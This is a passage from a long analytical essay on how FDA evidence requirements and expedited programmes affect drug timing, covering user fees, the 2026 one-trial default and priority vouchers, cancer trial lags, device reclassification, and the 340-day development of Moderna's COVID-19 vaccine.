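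To check safety, Chandra and colleagues counted reports of adverse events, which range from headaches to deaths, and divided them by the number of patients who took each drug. Breakthrough drugs had higher rates in the raw data, but the difference disappeared when the researchers compared them with similar drugs. This is only partly reassuring, because they looked only at the first three and five months after approval and relied on doctors, patients, lawyers and companies, who do not report everything. The study also does not show whether the drugs worked as well as the early results had suggested. The algorithm could match drugs only on recorded characteristics, so some of the 24 per cent may arise because breakthrough drugs have larger effects, which are easier to demonstrate.

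### The generic-drug backlog

Fees took much longer to speed up reviews of generic drugs, which are copies of drugs whose patents have expired. Congress created a separate fee programme for them in 2012, and the median time to approval then rose from 32 months to 42. More than 2,800 applications were already waiting when the programme began, and the FDA had to hire and train people before it could review them faster. The first deadlines for new applications applied only to those submitted from October 2014.

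The median rose partly because the FDA was clearing its backlog. An application that has sat in the queue for four years does not count towards the median until it is approved, so an agency that starts working through old applications will appear to get slower. Darrow and colleagues found that the FDA approved a median of 588 generics a year in 2013–2018, about double the 284 a year between 1985 and the 2012 law. Still, companies that had paid fees expecting quick results had to wait, and so did patients who needed cheaper drugs.

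### The price of speed

Several of the FDA's expedited programs let companies postpone evidence until after approval, and companies often fail to deliver it on time. Thomas Moore and Curt Furberg followed the drugs that the FDA approved in 2008. Companies had made 85 commitments to carry out further studies, and five years later they had met only 26. In trials, a median of 104 patients had taken each drug with an expedited review, compared with 580 for the others, so the missing studies mattered more for the expedited drugs.

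The delays are not surprising. A company earns nothing from a drug until it finishes the trials needed for approval, so it has a strong reason to hurry. Once the drug is on sale, a further trial can only confirm what the company already tells doctors or lead to the product's withdrawal. Patients may also be reluctant to join a trial in which they might get a placebo when they could get the drug on prescription. The FDA can withdraw an approval, but that means taking the drug away from people who believe it works.

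Makena, an injection to prevent premature birth, shows how long this can take. The FDA gave it accelerated approval in 2011 because women who received it in one trial were less likely to deliver before 37 weeks. In 2019, a confirmatory trial of about 1,700 women found that it neither prevented early births nor made babies healthier. The FDA didn't withdraw the approval until 2023, so women could get an apparently useless drug for 12 years, including four after the trial failed. In December 2022, Congress let the agency require that a confirmatory trial be under way before it grants accelerated approval.

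The user-fee deadlines may also have done harm. In 2008 Daniel Carpenter, Evan Zucker and Jerry Avorn showed that the deadlines had bunched approvals into the last two months before a decision was due. Drugs approved in those months were more likely than others to leave the market for safety reasons or to need a severe new warning. FDA staff disputed the data and said the effect disappeared once they corrected the data. Carpenter and his colleagues made their own corrections and still found the effect.

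Even if the pattern is real, it may not be due to rushed reviewers alone. Difficult applications take longer, so a drug with hidden problems is more likely to still be under review as the deadline approaches. But the comparison group included drugs approved after the deadline, whose applications were presumably at least as difficult. Cohen, Gurun and Li found in 2021 that drug approvals in several countries also surge in December, at the ends of months and before major holidays, and that those drugs later have more reported side effects. Holidays don't affect how difficult an application is, so this finding makes haste a more plausible cause. It also suggests that officials would bunch some decisions even without a user-fee law.

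Evidence is mixed on whether shorter reviews are linked to more adverse events. Chandra and colleagues cite two earlier studies that found a link and two that did not. Darrow and colleagues conclude that the FDA has come to accept less data and more surrogate measures. The share of approvals supported by at least two pivotal trials fell from 80.6 per cent in 1995–1997 to 52.8 per cent in 2015–2017.

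### One trial as the default

In February 2026, Marty Makary, then the FDA's commissioner, and Vinay Prasad, who ran its centre for vaccines and other biological products, tried to turn that drift into policy by announcing a new default of one trial plus confirmatory evidence. In *One Pivotal Trial, the New Default Option for FDA Approval*, Prasad and Makary (2026) argued that a second trial costs between $30 million and $150 million and can take years, and that scientists now have other ways to tell whether a drug works, such as studying its mechanism. They kept the option of demanding two trials where the mechanism is vague or the trial relies on a surrogate endpoint.

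The traditional case for two trials rests on simple arithmetic, which Prasad and Makary accept. A drug that does nothing has about a 2.5 per cent chance of looking beneficial in one trial. Its chance of passing two independent trials by luck is

$$0.025 \times 0.025 = 0.000625$$

or about 6 in 10,000, compared with 250 in 10,000 for a single trial. They object that companies do not test inert substances at random. By the time a drug reaches a pivotal trial, there is usually some reason to think it works.

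The importance of this objection depends on how many of the drugs work. Suppose that 300 of every 1,000 drugs entering pivotal trials are effective, roughly in line with the FDA's figure of 25 to 30 per cent getting through Phase 3, and that each trial detects an effective drug 90 per cent of the time. A one-trial rule would then pass 270 effective drugs and about 18 useless ones. A two-trial rule would pass 243 effective drugs and, on average, less than one useless one. The second trial therefore keeps out about 17 useless drugs but also loses 27 effective ones, and it adds expense and delay. Good confirmatory evidence would catch some of the 18, and badly designed trials would let more through, so the quality of the single trial becomes very important.

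Former officials mostly criticised how the FDA announced the policy. *Experts react to FDA's shift to single pivotal trials for most drugs* (Al-Faruque, 2026) quotes Peter Pitts, a former associate commissioner, asking whether anyone had been consulted. Robert Califf, a former commissioner, found the approach reasonable but thought a journal article was too short for the necessary detail. Richard Pazdur, who had led the agency's cancer work for years, told *The Wall Street Journal* that the change and its announcement were among his reasons for leaving.

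The FDA gave more detail in June in a revised draft of its *Demonstrating Substantial Evidence of Effectiveness for Human Drug and Biological Products* (2026). The law firm Latham & Watkins (2026), in *FDA Revises Draft Guidance on Demonstrating Substantial Evidence of Effectiveness*, reads the draft as making one trial the formal default while largely describing existing practice. A company relying on one trial will generally need either a "highly persuasive" result or strong confirmatory evidence. Comments closed on 22 September, and the agency had apparently not issued a final version by early December. Even a final version would not be binding. The change will save little time for the many drugs that already needed only one trial, but it could save years in fields where the FDA has usually asked for two.

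### The national priority vouchers

Makary's other major change was the Commissioner's National Priority Voucher, which the FDA announced in June 2025. The agency promised to decide on certain drugs in one to two months instead of 10 to 12. It counted that time from the filing of a complete application and planned about 60 days of preparatory work with the company beforehand, so the whole process would take closer to four months.

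A drug could qualify by treating a large unmet need or answering a health crisis, but also by being made in the United States or being affordable. Unlike the tropical-disease vouchers, these could not be sold. The first approval, on 9 December 2025, went to Augmentin XR, a version of an antibiotic that doctors had used for decades (Becker's Hospital Review, *5 updates on FDA's expedited drug review activity*). Later approvals included the first gene therapy for inherited deafness and, in July 2026, Merck's Lipfendra, which Fidler (2026), in *Merck wins first approval of a PCSK9 cholesterol pill*, describes as the first pill to block a protein that regulates cholesterol.

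McGovern (2026) reports in *FDA Reportedly Shelves Commissioner's National Priority Voucher Program* that by November 2026 the FDA had awarded 22 vouchers and approved 12 of the drugs, several of them at least eight months sooner than usual. Eight months is twice what priority review saves. But the FDA approved the pancreatic cancer drug daraxonrasib, which had a voucher, on a timetable typical of breakthrough cancer drugs, so it might well have arrived just as soon without one.

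Critics objected to both the speed and the choice of drugs. Peter Stein, a former head of the FDA's Office of New Drugs, called the timeline almost "an insult to the FDA reviewers", as RAPS, a society for regulatory professionals, reported in *DIA*. Representative Diana DeGette (2026), in *Opening Statement as Prepared for Delivery*, complained that the programme had no predefined criteria and rewarded general agreement with the administration's priorities. The consumer group CSPI (2026) noted that 10 of the 22 drugs belonged to companies that had made pricing deals with the White House, and that the FDA announced three vouchers for psychedelic drugs six days after President Trump ordered such vouchers on 18 April 2026.

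The overlap with pricing deals does not prove favouritism, since affordability was one of the stated criteria and large companies may have been more likely to both make deals and have promising drugs. But the vague criteria make favouritism hard to rule out. The FDA maintained on its *Commissioner's National Priority Voucher (CNPV) Pilot Program* page that the relevant product centre still made each approval decision by its normal process, but this does not explain why a drug went to the front of the queue. The older programmes rank drugs by disease and medical promise, while the voucher programme allowed the FDA to also rank them by price or the location of a factory.

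Makary resigned in May 2026, and the FDA has awarded no new vouchers since. In November Reuters reported that the agency had shelved the programme, but the Department of Health and Human Services denied this. According to McGovern's account of the report, career scientists have taken back control of the timetable for the nine drugs still in the programme. A company that planned its launch around a two-month review may therefore wait much longer.

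The agency has also lost many of the people it needs to meet its deadlines. DeGette put the job cuts of early 2025 at 3,500 and said in July 2026 that the FDA was trying to hire thousands of replacements. Bilodeau (2026) reported in *The FDA has over 1k open jobs* that it still had more than 1,000 vacancies in November. Its leadership has also been unsettled. Bascom and Cooper (2026) reported in *HHS names new acting FDA commissioner* that Kyle Diamantas, Makary's temporary replacement, had submitted a resignation effective 4 December. In November, the White House had withdrawn its nominee for the permanent post.

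Sara Brenner, a former member of the FDA's medical-device staff, is now acting commissioner for the second time. Some analysts quoted in *Sara Brenner again tapped to lead FDA as 'acting' commissioner* (Gardner, 2026) expect the agency to have no permanent head for the rest of Trump's term. The user-fee law is due for renewal in 2027, so an acting commissioner may be in charge when Congress settles the next five years of fees and deadlines.

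## Cancer trials: how required evidence changes which drugs are developed

The FDA's expedited programs prioritize among drugs that companies have already decided to develop. The requirement to prove that a drug works influences that earlier decision. *Do Firms Underinvest in Long-Term Research?* (Budish, Roin and Williams, 2015) studies this effect in cancer, where proving that a drug works takes a few years for some patients and nearly two decades for others. The paper is the clearest evidence that licensing can unintentionally change the order in which technologies are developed.

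When they wrote, the FDA had approved eight lung cancer drugs in five years, all for the most advanced form of the disease. One of them, Avastin, extended patients' survival from 10.3 months to 12.3. The agency had never approved a drug to prevent lung cancer, and had approved only six to prevent cancer of any kind.

### Three years or eighteen

A company normally has to show that its cancer drug helps patients live longer. It cannot show this until enough patients in the trial have died, so trials take longer when the patients are healthier at the start.

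Two prostate cancer trials published in 2011 show how much longer a trial can take when patients are expected to live longer. The first enrolled men whose cancer had spread to other parts of the body, about 20 per cent of whom live five years. Researchers followed them for a median of 12.8 months and found that the treatment added 3.9 months of life. The trial took 3 years. The second enrolled men whose cancer had not spread, about 80 per cent of whom live at least five years. Researchers followed them for a median of 9.1 years, and the trial took 18 years. Cougar Biotechnology, a private company, paid for the first trial, and the US government's National Cancer Institute paid for the second.

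If the trial were the only delay between invention and use, a late-stage cancer treatment could be invented up to 15 years after an early-stage one and still reach patients first, though nobody at the FDA chose that order.

The long trial also uses up the patent. A US patent lasts 20 years from filing, and drug companies file before they start human trials, because a rival might otherwise patent the drug first. After an 18-year trial, a company would have at most two years of patent left. Two measures make up for only part of this loss. A 1984 law gives back half a year of patent for each year in trials, up to five years. The FDA also protects new drugs from copies for a fixed period after approval, such as five years for a new molecule.

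Companies may also avoid an 18-year trial, even when the patent would outlast it, because their managers care more about profits in the next few years than shareholders or society would want.

### Where the trials are

Budish and colleagues counted the cancer trials in a National Cancer Institute registry from 1973 to 2011 and matched them to records of how long patients survived. They counted a trial open to patients at several stages of cancer once for each stage.

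| Stage of cancer | Patients alive after five years | Trials |
|---|---|---|
| Recurrent (the cancer has come back) | Few, but not measured | 17,679 |
| Metastatic (it has spread to distant organs) | About 10% | 11,923 |
| Regional (it has spread nearby) | About 50% | 10,404 |
| Localised (it has not spread) | About 70% | 6,083 |
| In situ (the earliest stage) | Nearly all, but not measured | 152 |
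| Prevention | Not applicable | 523 |

The researchers compared 201 combinations of cancer type and stage and found that a five-year survival rate 10 percentage points higher went with 8.7 per cent fewer trials. The relationship was about as strong when they left out metastatic cancers, and when they compared stages of the same cancer. It also hardly changed when they divided the number of trials by the years of life lost to each stage, so it does not simply reflect how much harm each stage does.

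This pattern could have innocent explanations. Early cancers might offer scientists fewer leads, or dying patients might be willing to pay more for treatment. Even if long trials do discourage companies, that could be reasonable, because everyone would rather have a drug sooner. The researchers tested each of these objections separately.

### Blood cancers and public money

The first test used leukaemias and lymphomas. Doctors can judge from blood-cell counts and bone marrow whether these cancers are in remission, and the FDA accepts those measures as surrogate endpoints. In a sample of drug approvals, 92 per cent of those for blood cancers relied on a surrogate, compared with 53 per cent for other cancers. Trials of drugs for slow-killing blood cancers therefore don't need to be especially long.

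If long trials deter companies, the shortage of trials for patients with good prospects should disappear in blood cancers, and it did. The number of trials fell as survival improved among other cancers but rose among blood cancers. At a given survival rate, blood cancers had 112 per cent more trials than other cancers, or roughly 60 to 80 per cent more after adjusting for market size. From this comparison, the researchers estimated that each year cut from the lag raises research investment by 7 to 23 per cent.

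The deadliest blood cancers, for which a surrogate saves little time, had about as many trials as equally deadly cancers elsewhere in the body. If blood cancers were simply easier to study, the deadliest ones should have attracted extra trials too. This makes a general lack of demand or of scientific leads an unlikely explanation. However, the science may have been unusually promising for the slower blood cancers in particular, and there are few types of blood cancer to compare.

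The second test compared privately and publicly funded trials to see whether companies avoid long trials more than a funder without shareholders or patents would. For each 10-point rise in five-year survival, the number of publicly funded trials fell by 8.6 per cent, and the number of privately funded trials fell by a further 4.4 per cent. Of about 120 trials that lasted more than 20 years and had a recorded sponsor, essentially all had public funding.

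Public funders may take on long trials because companies won't. The gap between public and private trials would then be a poor measure of how far companies depart from the ideal, though it would still mean that they run too few long trials. The registry also lacks sponsor data for about half its trials, but this would bias the comparison only if the omissions were related to survival, which the researchers had no reason to expect.

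The six prevention drugs fit the same pattern, as no company had brought a cancer prevention drug to market by paying for a trial long enough to count cancer cases. Four won approval on surrogate endpoints. The vaccines against cervical cancer, for example, had to prevent infection with the human papillomavirus, which researchers can detect long before a tumour appears. The other two drugs relied mainly on publicly funded trials. One of them, tamoxifen, was already sold as a cancer treatment when a public trial supported its approval in 1998 for preventing breast cancer in high-risk women.

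These findings show which projects companies start, not when drugs arrive, so it is partly an inference that the required evidence changes the order in which drugs arrive. The inference is fairly safe, because any drug that reaches patients arrives before one that nobody tests.

### 890,000 years of life

Budish and colleagues also estimated how much the long lags reduced survival. Between 1973 and 2003, survival improved about equally for blood cancers and other cancers among the deadliest types, but among cancers that were already more survivable in 1973, it improved much more for blood cancers. They then asked what would have happened if survival for the other cancers had improved as it did for blood cancers.

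On average, five-year survival in the other cancers would have been 13.2 percentage points higher. In their data, going from no chance of surviving five years to certainty is worth 8.1 years of life, so the average gain is

$$8.1 \times 0.132 \approx 1.07 \text{ years per patient}$$

They did this separately for each cancer type and stage, then multiplied each result by the number of Americans diagnosed in 2003. The total was about 890,000 life-years, worth $89 billion at $100,000 per life-year.

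The calculation generously assumes that every other cancer could have had a surrogate as good as blood counts, and that the extra research would have been as productive as it was in blood cancers. Even if both assumptions hold, the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from $7 billion to $172 billion, or from 70,000 to 1.7 million life-years. On the other hand, the estimate covers only people diagnosed with cancer, so it leaves out anyone whom a prevention drug would have kept healthy.

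Earlier diagnosis can make survival appear to improve even when patients are no better off. But screening spread mainly for the other cancers, such as breast and prostate, so it should have made their survival look better and narrowed the gap.

### How much is due to licensing?

Shorter trials would help patients even if companies were perfectly patient and patents never expired, so the researchers warn against treating the 890,000 life-years as the harm done by companies' bias against long projects. The researchers also did not estimate how much of the bias comes from patents and how much from impatience.

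Its model does show how the causes interact. Write $L$ for the lag between patent and sale, $P$ for the length of the patent, and $\delta$ for the factor by which society discounts each later year, allowing for the chance that a better drug comes along. Let $\eta$ be the extra discount an impatient company applies, with $\eta = 1$ meaning none. Assume that copies wipe out the company's profits once the patent expires. The company's years of monopoly, as a share of the drug's whole useful life, are then

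$$\frac{1-\delta}{1-\eta\delta}\left(\eta^{L} - \eta^{P}\,\delta^{\,P-L}\right)$$

with both periods discounted. The table applies this to lags of 3 and 18 years, with made-up values of 0.95 for $\delta$ and, where the company is impatient, 0.95 for $\eta$.

| Case | Share with a 3-year lag | Share with an 18-year lag |
|---|---|---|
| Patient company, patent never expires | 100% | 100% |
| Impatient company, patent never expires | 44.0% | 20.4% |
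| Patient company, 20-year patent | 58.2% | 9.8% |
| Impatient company, 20-year patent | 36.3% | 3.8% |

In the first row, the long lag reduces the drug's value equally for the company and for society, so the company has no special reason to avoid it. With these numbers, impatience alone favours the quick drug by a factor of about 2, the patent alone by about 6, and the two together by nearly 10.

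Licensing lengthens the lag $L$ by requiring proof of longer survival before a drug can be sold. This requirement creates most of the difference between 3 years and 18, which the patent and the company's impatience turn into a bias in which drugs are developed. Removing either the requirement or the combined effect of the patent and impatience would remove much of the bias, so giving separate percentages for licensing and patents would count the same loss twice. Some of the lag would remain without licensing, since doctors would still want evidence.

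### When the FDA asks for less

Medical devices provide a more direct test, because the FDA sometimes changes how much evidence it requires for a whole type of device. It puts the riskiest devices in Class III, which generally requires clinical evidence. For a Class II device, a company usually has to show only that the device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. In a survey of mostly young companies, meeting FDA requirements cost an average of $75 million for a Class III device and $24 million for a Class II device.

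Rogers (2025), in *Regulating the Innovators*, followed 12 device types, including daily-wear soft contact lenses, that the FDA moved from Class III to Class II on its own initiative. Patent filings rose by about 140 per cent and submissions of new devices by about 315 per cent, compared with similar types that the FDA did not move. Companies new to the FDA went from entering each device type about once every 14 years to about once every two years. Submissions jumped at once, probably in part because companies already had products ready or on sale in Europe, while patents rose gradually, as expected from new research. Rogers found no effect on closely related device types, so the increase doesn't seem to have come simply from inventors leaving neighbouring fields.

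Rogers concludes that severe adverse events did not increase, but the evidence for these 12 device types is less reassuring. In the preferred comparison, reported hospitalisations rose by about three a year for each type, from a base of one every four years, and the rise was statistically significant. Two other comparisons gave rises of similar size that were not statistically significant. More devices in use will produce more reports even if each device is just as safe, and Rogers could link only three of the 12 types to data on use, too few to correct for this.

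Safety improved when the FDA moved lower-risk devices from Class II to Class I, which generally requires no review before sale. Rogers thinks this is because manufacturers lost a legal defence that FDA clearance had given them, which made lawsuits a greater threat. Both sets of results apply to established products. Rogers estimates that moving a device type out of Class III is expected to harm safety until the type has been around for about 30 years, and to improve it after that.

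Stern (2017), in *Innovation under Regulatory Uncertainty*, found that the first device of its kind spent 34 per cent (7.2 months) longer in FDA review than later ones. Stern estimated the cost of such a delay at 7 per cent or more of the total cost of bringing a high-risk device to market. Earlier studies had instead found an advantage for the first drug of its kind.

Stern found that approval took longer because neither the company nor the FDA knew what evidence would be enough, and that the novelty of the technology had little to do with it. After the agency published guidelines for nine kinds of device, approval times for later applicants fell by about 40 per cent, or 6.1 months, according to Smith School of Business' *Counting the Costs, and Opportunities, of Medical Tech Regulation*. FDA advice seems to have helped breakthrough drugs in a similar way, as Chandra and colleagues found.

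The extra seven months of review is short compared with the time companies spend gathering evidence. Rising and Moscovitch (2015), in *Characteristics of Pivotal Trials and FDA Review of Innovative Devices*, found that pivotal trials for 27 devices that met an unmet medical need lasted a median of three years. A follower would therefore rarely overtake a pioneer because of the longer review alone. The delay probably has more effect on which companies are willing to go first. According to the business school, the share of financially constrained firms was 25 to 52 per cent lower among pioneers than among followers. If small companies with new ideas wait for another company to go first, the first device may arrive much more than seven months late.

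### The risk in a quicker measure

Accepting more surrogate endpoints for cancer drugs would save time and reduce the bias against early treatment. But the model Budish and colleagues use to show this assumes that the surrogate perfectly predicts how long patients will live.

Measures used in place of survival can mislead. Men with more extensive prostate cancer tend to have more prostate-specific antigen, or PSA, in their blood. But PSA does not make the cancer progress, so a drug could lower it without extending anyone's life. If the FDA accepted such a measure, companies would run more trials for early cancers, which would look like a success even though patients might gain nothing from them.

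Relying on a surrogate is most dangerous where it would save the most time. If survival takes 18 years to measure, it can take just as long to discover that the surrogate was wrong. Meanwhile, doctors may give the drug to people who would have stayed well for years without it. The follow-up trial that accelerated approval requires would come too late for many of them.

Other remedies would leave the required evidence, and therefore the length of trials, unchanged. Congress could start patent terms at approval, or lengthen the period for which the FDA protects drugs from copies. Neither change would address impatience, and patients would pay high prices for longer. The American Economic Association's *Are there "missing" cancer drugs?* (2015) adds that stronger patents may hold back later research. European device makers also lose patent time before their products reach the market, and they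 cannot recover it. *The European Medical Device Ecosystem* describes a 2026 economic model in which three extra years of protection for the riskiest devices would raise development effort for the European market by about 13 per cent. Governments could also subsidise long trials, which would work whether the problem is patents or impatience.

Finding reliable surrogates also takes a long time. For example, the Framingham Heart Study, a federally funded project lasting decades, identified high blood pressure and high LDL cholesterol as major risk factors for heart disease. Later trials helped confirm that both were useful surrogates, and the FDA approved almost all the drugs now used to prevent heart disease because they lowered one or the other. A single company would have had little reason to pay for the study, since every competitor could have used the results.

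## COVID-19 vaccines: approval in eleven months

Developing a vaccine usually takes ten years or longer, according to *Operation Warp Speed* (2020) by GAO, which audits federal programmes for Congress. GloPID-R, a network of research funders, puts the previous record at four years. In 2020 the American company Moderna took a COVID-19 vaccine from design to emergency authorisation in just over eleven months, and Pfizer and its partner BioNTech received authorisation a week earlier. Long cancer trials often aren't run because companies won't pay for them, but governments would pay for almost anything that saved time on COVID-19 vaccines. The time they still took is therefore a fair guide to how long testing has to take and how much the need for permission adds.

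### Moderna's 340 days

Chinese authorities shared the genetic sequence of the virus on 11 January 2020. Two days later, Moderna and US government scientists finalized the sequence of their vaccine. It consists of messenger RNA, a molecule that cells use to make a protein found on the virus's surface. The immune system then responds to that protein. Moderna completed the first batch for clinical trials on 7 February and shipped it on 24 February, after laboratory tests.

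| Stage | Dates in 2020 | Days | What saved time | What still took time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Design and first batch | 13 January to 7 February | 25 | Earlier research, and outside money for the batch | Making the vaccine |
| Preparing the first human trial | 7 February to 16 March | 38 | Some animal results could come later | Testing and shipping the batch |
| Phases 1 and 2 | 16 March to 27 July | 133 | Phase 3 began before either had finished | Measuring the response to two doses, four weeks apart |
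| Phase 3, up to the application | 27 July to 30 November | 126 | Factories were already making doses | Enrolment, infections and safety follow-up |
| FDA review | 30 November to 18 December | 18 | Moderna sent later data during the review | Checking the data and consulting outside advisers |

The review took about 5 per cent of the total time, within the usual 4 to 10 per cent for a drug. The faster review therefore explains little of the time saved, because evidence gathering had shortened by about the same proportion.

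The eleven months also exclude years of earlier research on related coronaviruses and on messenger RNA. CEPI's *Delivering Pandemic Vaccines in 100 Days* (2022) lists both among the reasons for the speed. CEPI is an international coalition that funds vaccine development, and it paid for Moderna's first batch. The deployment lag would be much longer if counted from the invention of the technology rather than of this particular vaccine.

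### What money and overlap could shorten

The US health and defence departments announced Operation Warp Speed on 15 May 2020. They wanted 300 million doses, the first by January 2021, and had committed about $13 billion by the end of 2020. For its report *Operation Warp Speed* (2021), GAO asked the six companies in the programme how they had saved time.

Companies saved much of the time by shortening the gaps between trials. One company said it would normally spend six months reviewing Phase 2 data before starting Phase 3, but this time it took three weeks. Every company that had reached Phase 3 by January 2021 had started it before finishing Phase 1. At least half had also begun human trials without first completing certain animal studies, either relying on results from other vaccines made in the same way or running the animal studies at the same time.

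The companies still did the early safety tests. According to slides from Moderna (2020), before starting Phase 3 the company needed safety and antibody results after the second dose in Phase 1, a safety report from Phase 2, and evidence from animals that the vaccine was protective and did not make a later infection worse.

Money made the most difference in manufacturing. A company would normally hesitate to mass-produce a vaccine that might fail its trial, but the government took on some of the risk. Moderna arranged for firms in the United States and Spain to fill and package commercial quantities before anyone knew whether the vaccine worked, according to its *Phase 3 study being conducted in collaboration with NIH and BARDA*. This shortened the wait for doses after the trial, though not the trial itself.

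Vaccine doses were still scarce after approval. By 31 January 2021, Moderna and Pfizer had released 63.7 million doses, about a third of what they were due to supply by the end of March. Materials that used to ship within a week were taking 4 to 12 weeks. One company also told the GAO that it had not taken the time to find the smallest effective dose, so its doses might be larger than necessary, and smaller ones could protect more people while supply was short.

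### Waiting for people to fall ill

Moderna's Phase 3 trial enrolled 30,415 adults at 99 sites in the United States, according to the company's *Clinical Study Report mRNA-1273-P301* (2025). Half got the vaccine and half got a saline placebo. The researchers then waited for some participants to catch COVID-19, counting only illnesses that began at least 14 days after the second dose. Because the second dose came four weeks after the first, no case could count until 7 September, six weeks into the trial.

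The timing of the trial's analyses depended on the number of COVID-19 cases among participants rather than on a set date. According to an FDA briefing document (2020), the final analysis would come at 151 cases, with interim analyses at 53 and 106. The fewer the cases, the stronger the result had to be, because repeated checks give an ineffective vaccine more chances to look effective by luck.

In the event there was one early look, at the 95 cases recorded by 7 November. Five were in the vaccine group and 90 in the placebo group. Since the groups were almost the same size, the vaccine's efficacy was roughly

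$$1 - \frac{5}{90} \approx 94\%$$

By 21 November there had been 11 cases in the vaccine group and 185 in the placebo group, which also gives an efficacy of about 94 per cent. All 30 severe cases were in the placebo group. Pfizer's trial of about 44,000 people had a similar result, with 8 cases in the vaccine group and 162 in the placebo group, according to *SARS-CoV-2 mRNA Vaccines*.

The trials had to be so large because few participants became counted cases. By late November, fewer than 1 in 100 of Moderna's participants had, so a trial of 3,000 people would have had only about 20 cases to compare. With more money, a trial can enroll more people. Doubling the number of participants roughly halves the wait for a given number of cases, but doesn't remove the first six weeks.

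The infection rate also affected how long trials took. Moderna's case count doubled in the two weeks after 7 November, probably because infections were rising across the country and more participants had passed the 14-day mark. *Progress and Pitfalls in the Quest for Effective SARS-CoV-2 (COVID-19) Vaccines* describes the concern that countries which suppressed the virus would have too few infections to test a vaccine.

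### Emergency authorisation

In a declared public health emergency, the FDA can let people use an unapproved product. The law requires only that it be reasonable to believe the product may work, that its known and potential benefits outweigh its risks, and that there is no adequate approved alternative. The company keeps gathering evidence for a full licence.

The FDA wanted much more evidence for COVID-19 vaccines, which millions of healthy people would take. It asked for a Phase 3 trial showing efficacy of at least 50 per cent, with statistical confidence that the true figure was above 30 per cent. Guidance published on 6 October 2020 also called for a median of two months' follow-up after the last dose. A licence generally needs at least six months of safety follow-up, so the emergency route saved about four months.

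The two-month rule caused a political fight. News organisations had reported that the White House was blocking the guidance (RAPS, *FDA issues COVID-19 vaccine EUA guidance after clash with White House*, 2020), though two officials denied this to New Hampshire Public Radio (2020). President Trump complained that the rules would make it harder to approve a vaccine before the election on 3 November and called them "just another political hit job", Roll Call reported.

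The rule did not prevent Moderna's vaccine from being authorized before the election, because the trial's first efficacy analysis used data up to 7 November, after the vote. The trial had reached the required two-month median follow-up by 21 November, so the rule probably delayed Moderna by about two weeks.

The FDA authorised Moderna's vaccine 41 days after the cut-off for the data that showed it worked. That was 12 per cent of the 340 days, and it includes the time Moderna spent analysing the results and preparing its application. For anyone who thinks a company should not sell a vaccine until a trial has shown that it works, 41 days is a reasonable upper limit on the delay that licensing added. Someone who would have let people take an unproven vaccine from the start of Phase 3 would count 144 days. Britain's regulator authorised Pfizer's vaccine on 2 December, nine days before the FDA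 did.

### What six months would cost

Mulligan estimated what a six-month delay in vaccines would cost the United States. Six months is a round number that readers can scale up or down, not an estimate of how long the FDA held the vaccines up. The simpler of Mulligan's two methods counts only deaths. It assumes 500,000 deaths a year without a vaccine, a vaccine that prevents 90 per cent of them, and a value of $2.1 million for each life:

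$$0.5 \times 500{,}000 \times 0.9 \times \$2.1\text{ million} \approx \$0.47\text{ trillion}$$

The usual value of a life in such calculations is about $10 million. Mulligan reduced it because the people who died of COVID-19 had, on average, far fewer healthy years ahead of them than the general population. Without that adjustment, the same calculation would give about $2.2 trillion.

The other method adds what people gave up to avoid infection, such as work and schooling. Mulligan had earlier estimated that shutting down all non-essential activity for six months would cost $4.3 trillion and reduce private production by 25.4 per cent. If a vaccine would raise production by 5 per cent, the cost of going without it is 5/25.4 of $4.3 trillion, or about $0.85 trillion. Mulligan then adds the deaths, assuming that a vaccine would reduce them by 33 to 67 per cent rather than 90 per cent because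 vaccinated people go out more.

| Assumed gain in production from a vaccine | Cost of avoiding infection ($ trillion) | Cost of deaths ($ trillion) | Total ($ trillion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 0.51 | 0.17 to 0.35 | 0.68 to 0.86 |
| 5% | 0.85 | 0.17 to 0.35 | 1.02 to 1.20 |
| 10% | 1.70 | 0.17 to 0.35 | 1.87 to 2.05 |

Most of the range comes from the assumed gain in production. Raising that gain from 3 to 10 per cent adds about $1.2 trillion, while going from the lowest to the highest figure for deaths adds less than $0.2 trillion. Mulligan offers the three percentages as plausible values and does not estimate them from data.

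Scaled to 41 days, the estimates from the two methods range from about $0.1 trillion to $0.46 trillion. Even the lower figure is probably too high for this delay. Mulligan assumes that late approval postpones manufacturing and everything else that follows by the same amount, but the factories were already running. By the end of December, companies had distributed at least 14 million doses in the United States, enough for 7 million people, and fewer would have been available in early November.

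### Challenge trials and the case for waiting

In March 2020, Eyal, Lipsitch and Smith argued in *Human Challenge Studies to Accelerate Coronavirus Vaccine Licensure* that human challenge trials could replace Phase 3 trials and save "many months". In a challenge trial, researchers give volunteers the vaccine or a placebo and then deliberately infect them, instead of waiting for them to catch the virus. Researchers had already used such trials for cholera, malaria and typhoid vaccines, according to *The Emergency Response Capacity of Plant-Based Biopharmaceutical Manufacturing*. *Ethically utilising COVID-19 host-genomic data* reports that more than 30,000 people volunteered for COVID-19 challenge trials.

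Doctors had no treatment that could cure COVID-19 as antibiotics cure typhoid, so volunteers in challenge trials, who are deliberately infected, would have had to be young and healthy. That would have left doubt about whether the vaccine protected the old. The World Health Organization supported challenge trials on strict conditions about consent and risk. In October, more than 100 scientists and other professionals, including 15 Nobel laureates, called for them in an open letter to the British authorities. *Leishmaniac Quest for Developing a Novel Vaccine Platform* dates the start of the first British study to March 2021, by which time the public was already getting vaccines.

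For Moderna's vaccine, a challenge trial alone would have saved very little time. Moderna's actual trial had its efficacy result two weeks before it had two months of safety follow-up, so an earlier result would have meant a longer wait for the safety data. Saving months would also have required the FDA to drop the two-month rule, or Moderna to start giving the vaccine to thousands of people much earlier. Challenge trials would be far more useful for a disease that spreads slowly or comes in short outbreaks.

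The case for acting earlier rests on how many people were dying. By 11 December 2020, COVID-19 had killed over 296,000 Americans. Watson, Barnsley and colleagues estimate in *Global impact of the first year of COVID-19 vaccination* (2022) that vaccines prevented 14.4 million deaths worldwide in their first year. For a nursing-home resident in the autumn of 2020, a vaccine with promising antibody results and a few months of safety data might well have been worth the risk.

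In October, FDA vaccine officials Krause and Gruber (2020) explained the two-month wait in *Emergency Use Authorization of Covid Vaccines*. Side effects plausibly linked to a vaccine generally start within six weeks, they wrote, so two months leaves time for them to appear and for doctors to investigate. The second month might also begin to show whether protection fades quickly. They warned that a shorter wait "could destroy the scientific credibility" of the decision.

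Credibility matters because a vaccine works only if people take it. If a vaccine brings the same benefit every month for a year, authorising it a month sooner gives 13 months of benefit instead of 12. That gain disappears if the haste makes about 8 per cent fewer people take it. Nobody knows whether an earlier decision would have deterred that many people, and Mulligan leaves the FDA's reputation to future research. The omission matters because a loss of trust could have spread to other vaccines.

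Waiting does less to reveal rare harms. If a side effect affects 1 person in 5,000, the chance that a trial with 15,000 vaccinated people sees no case of it at all is

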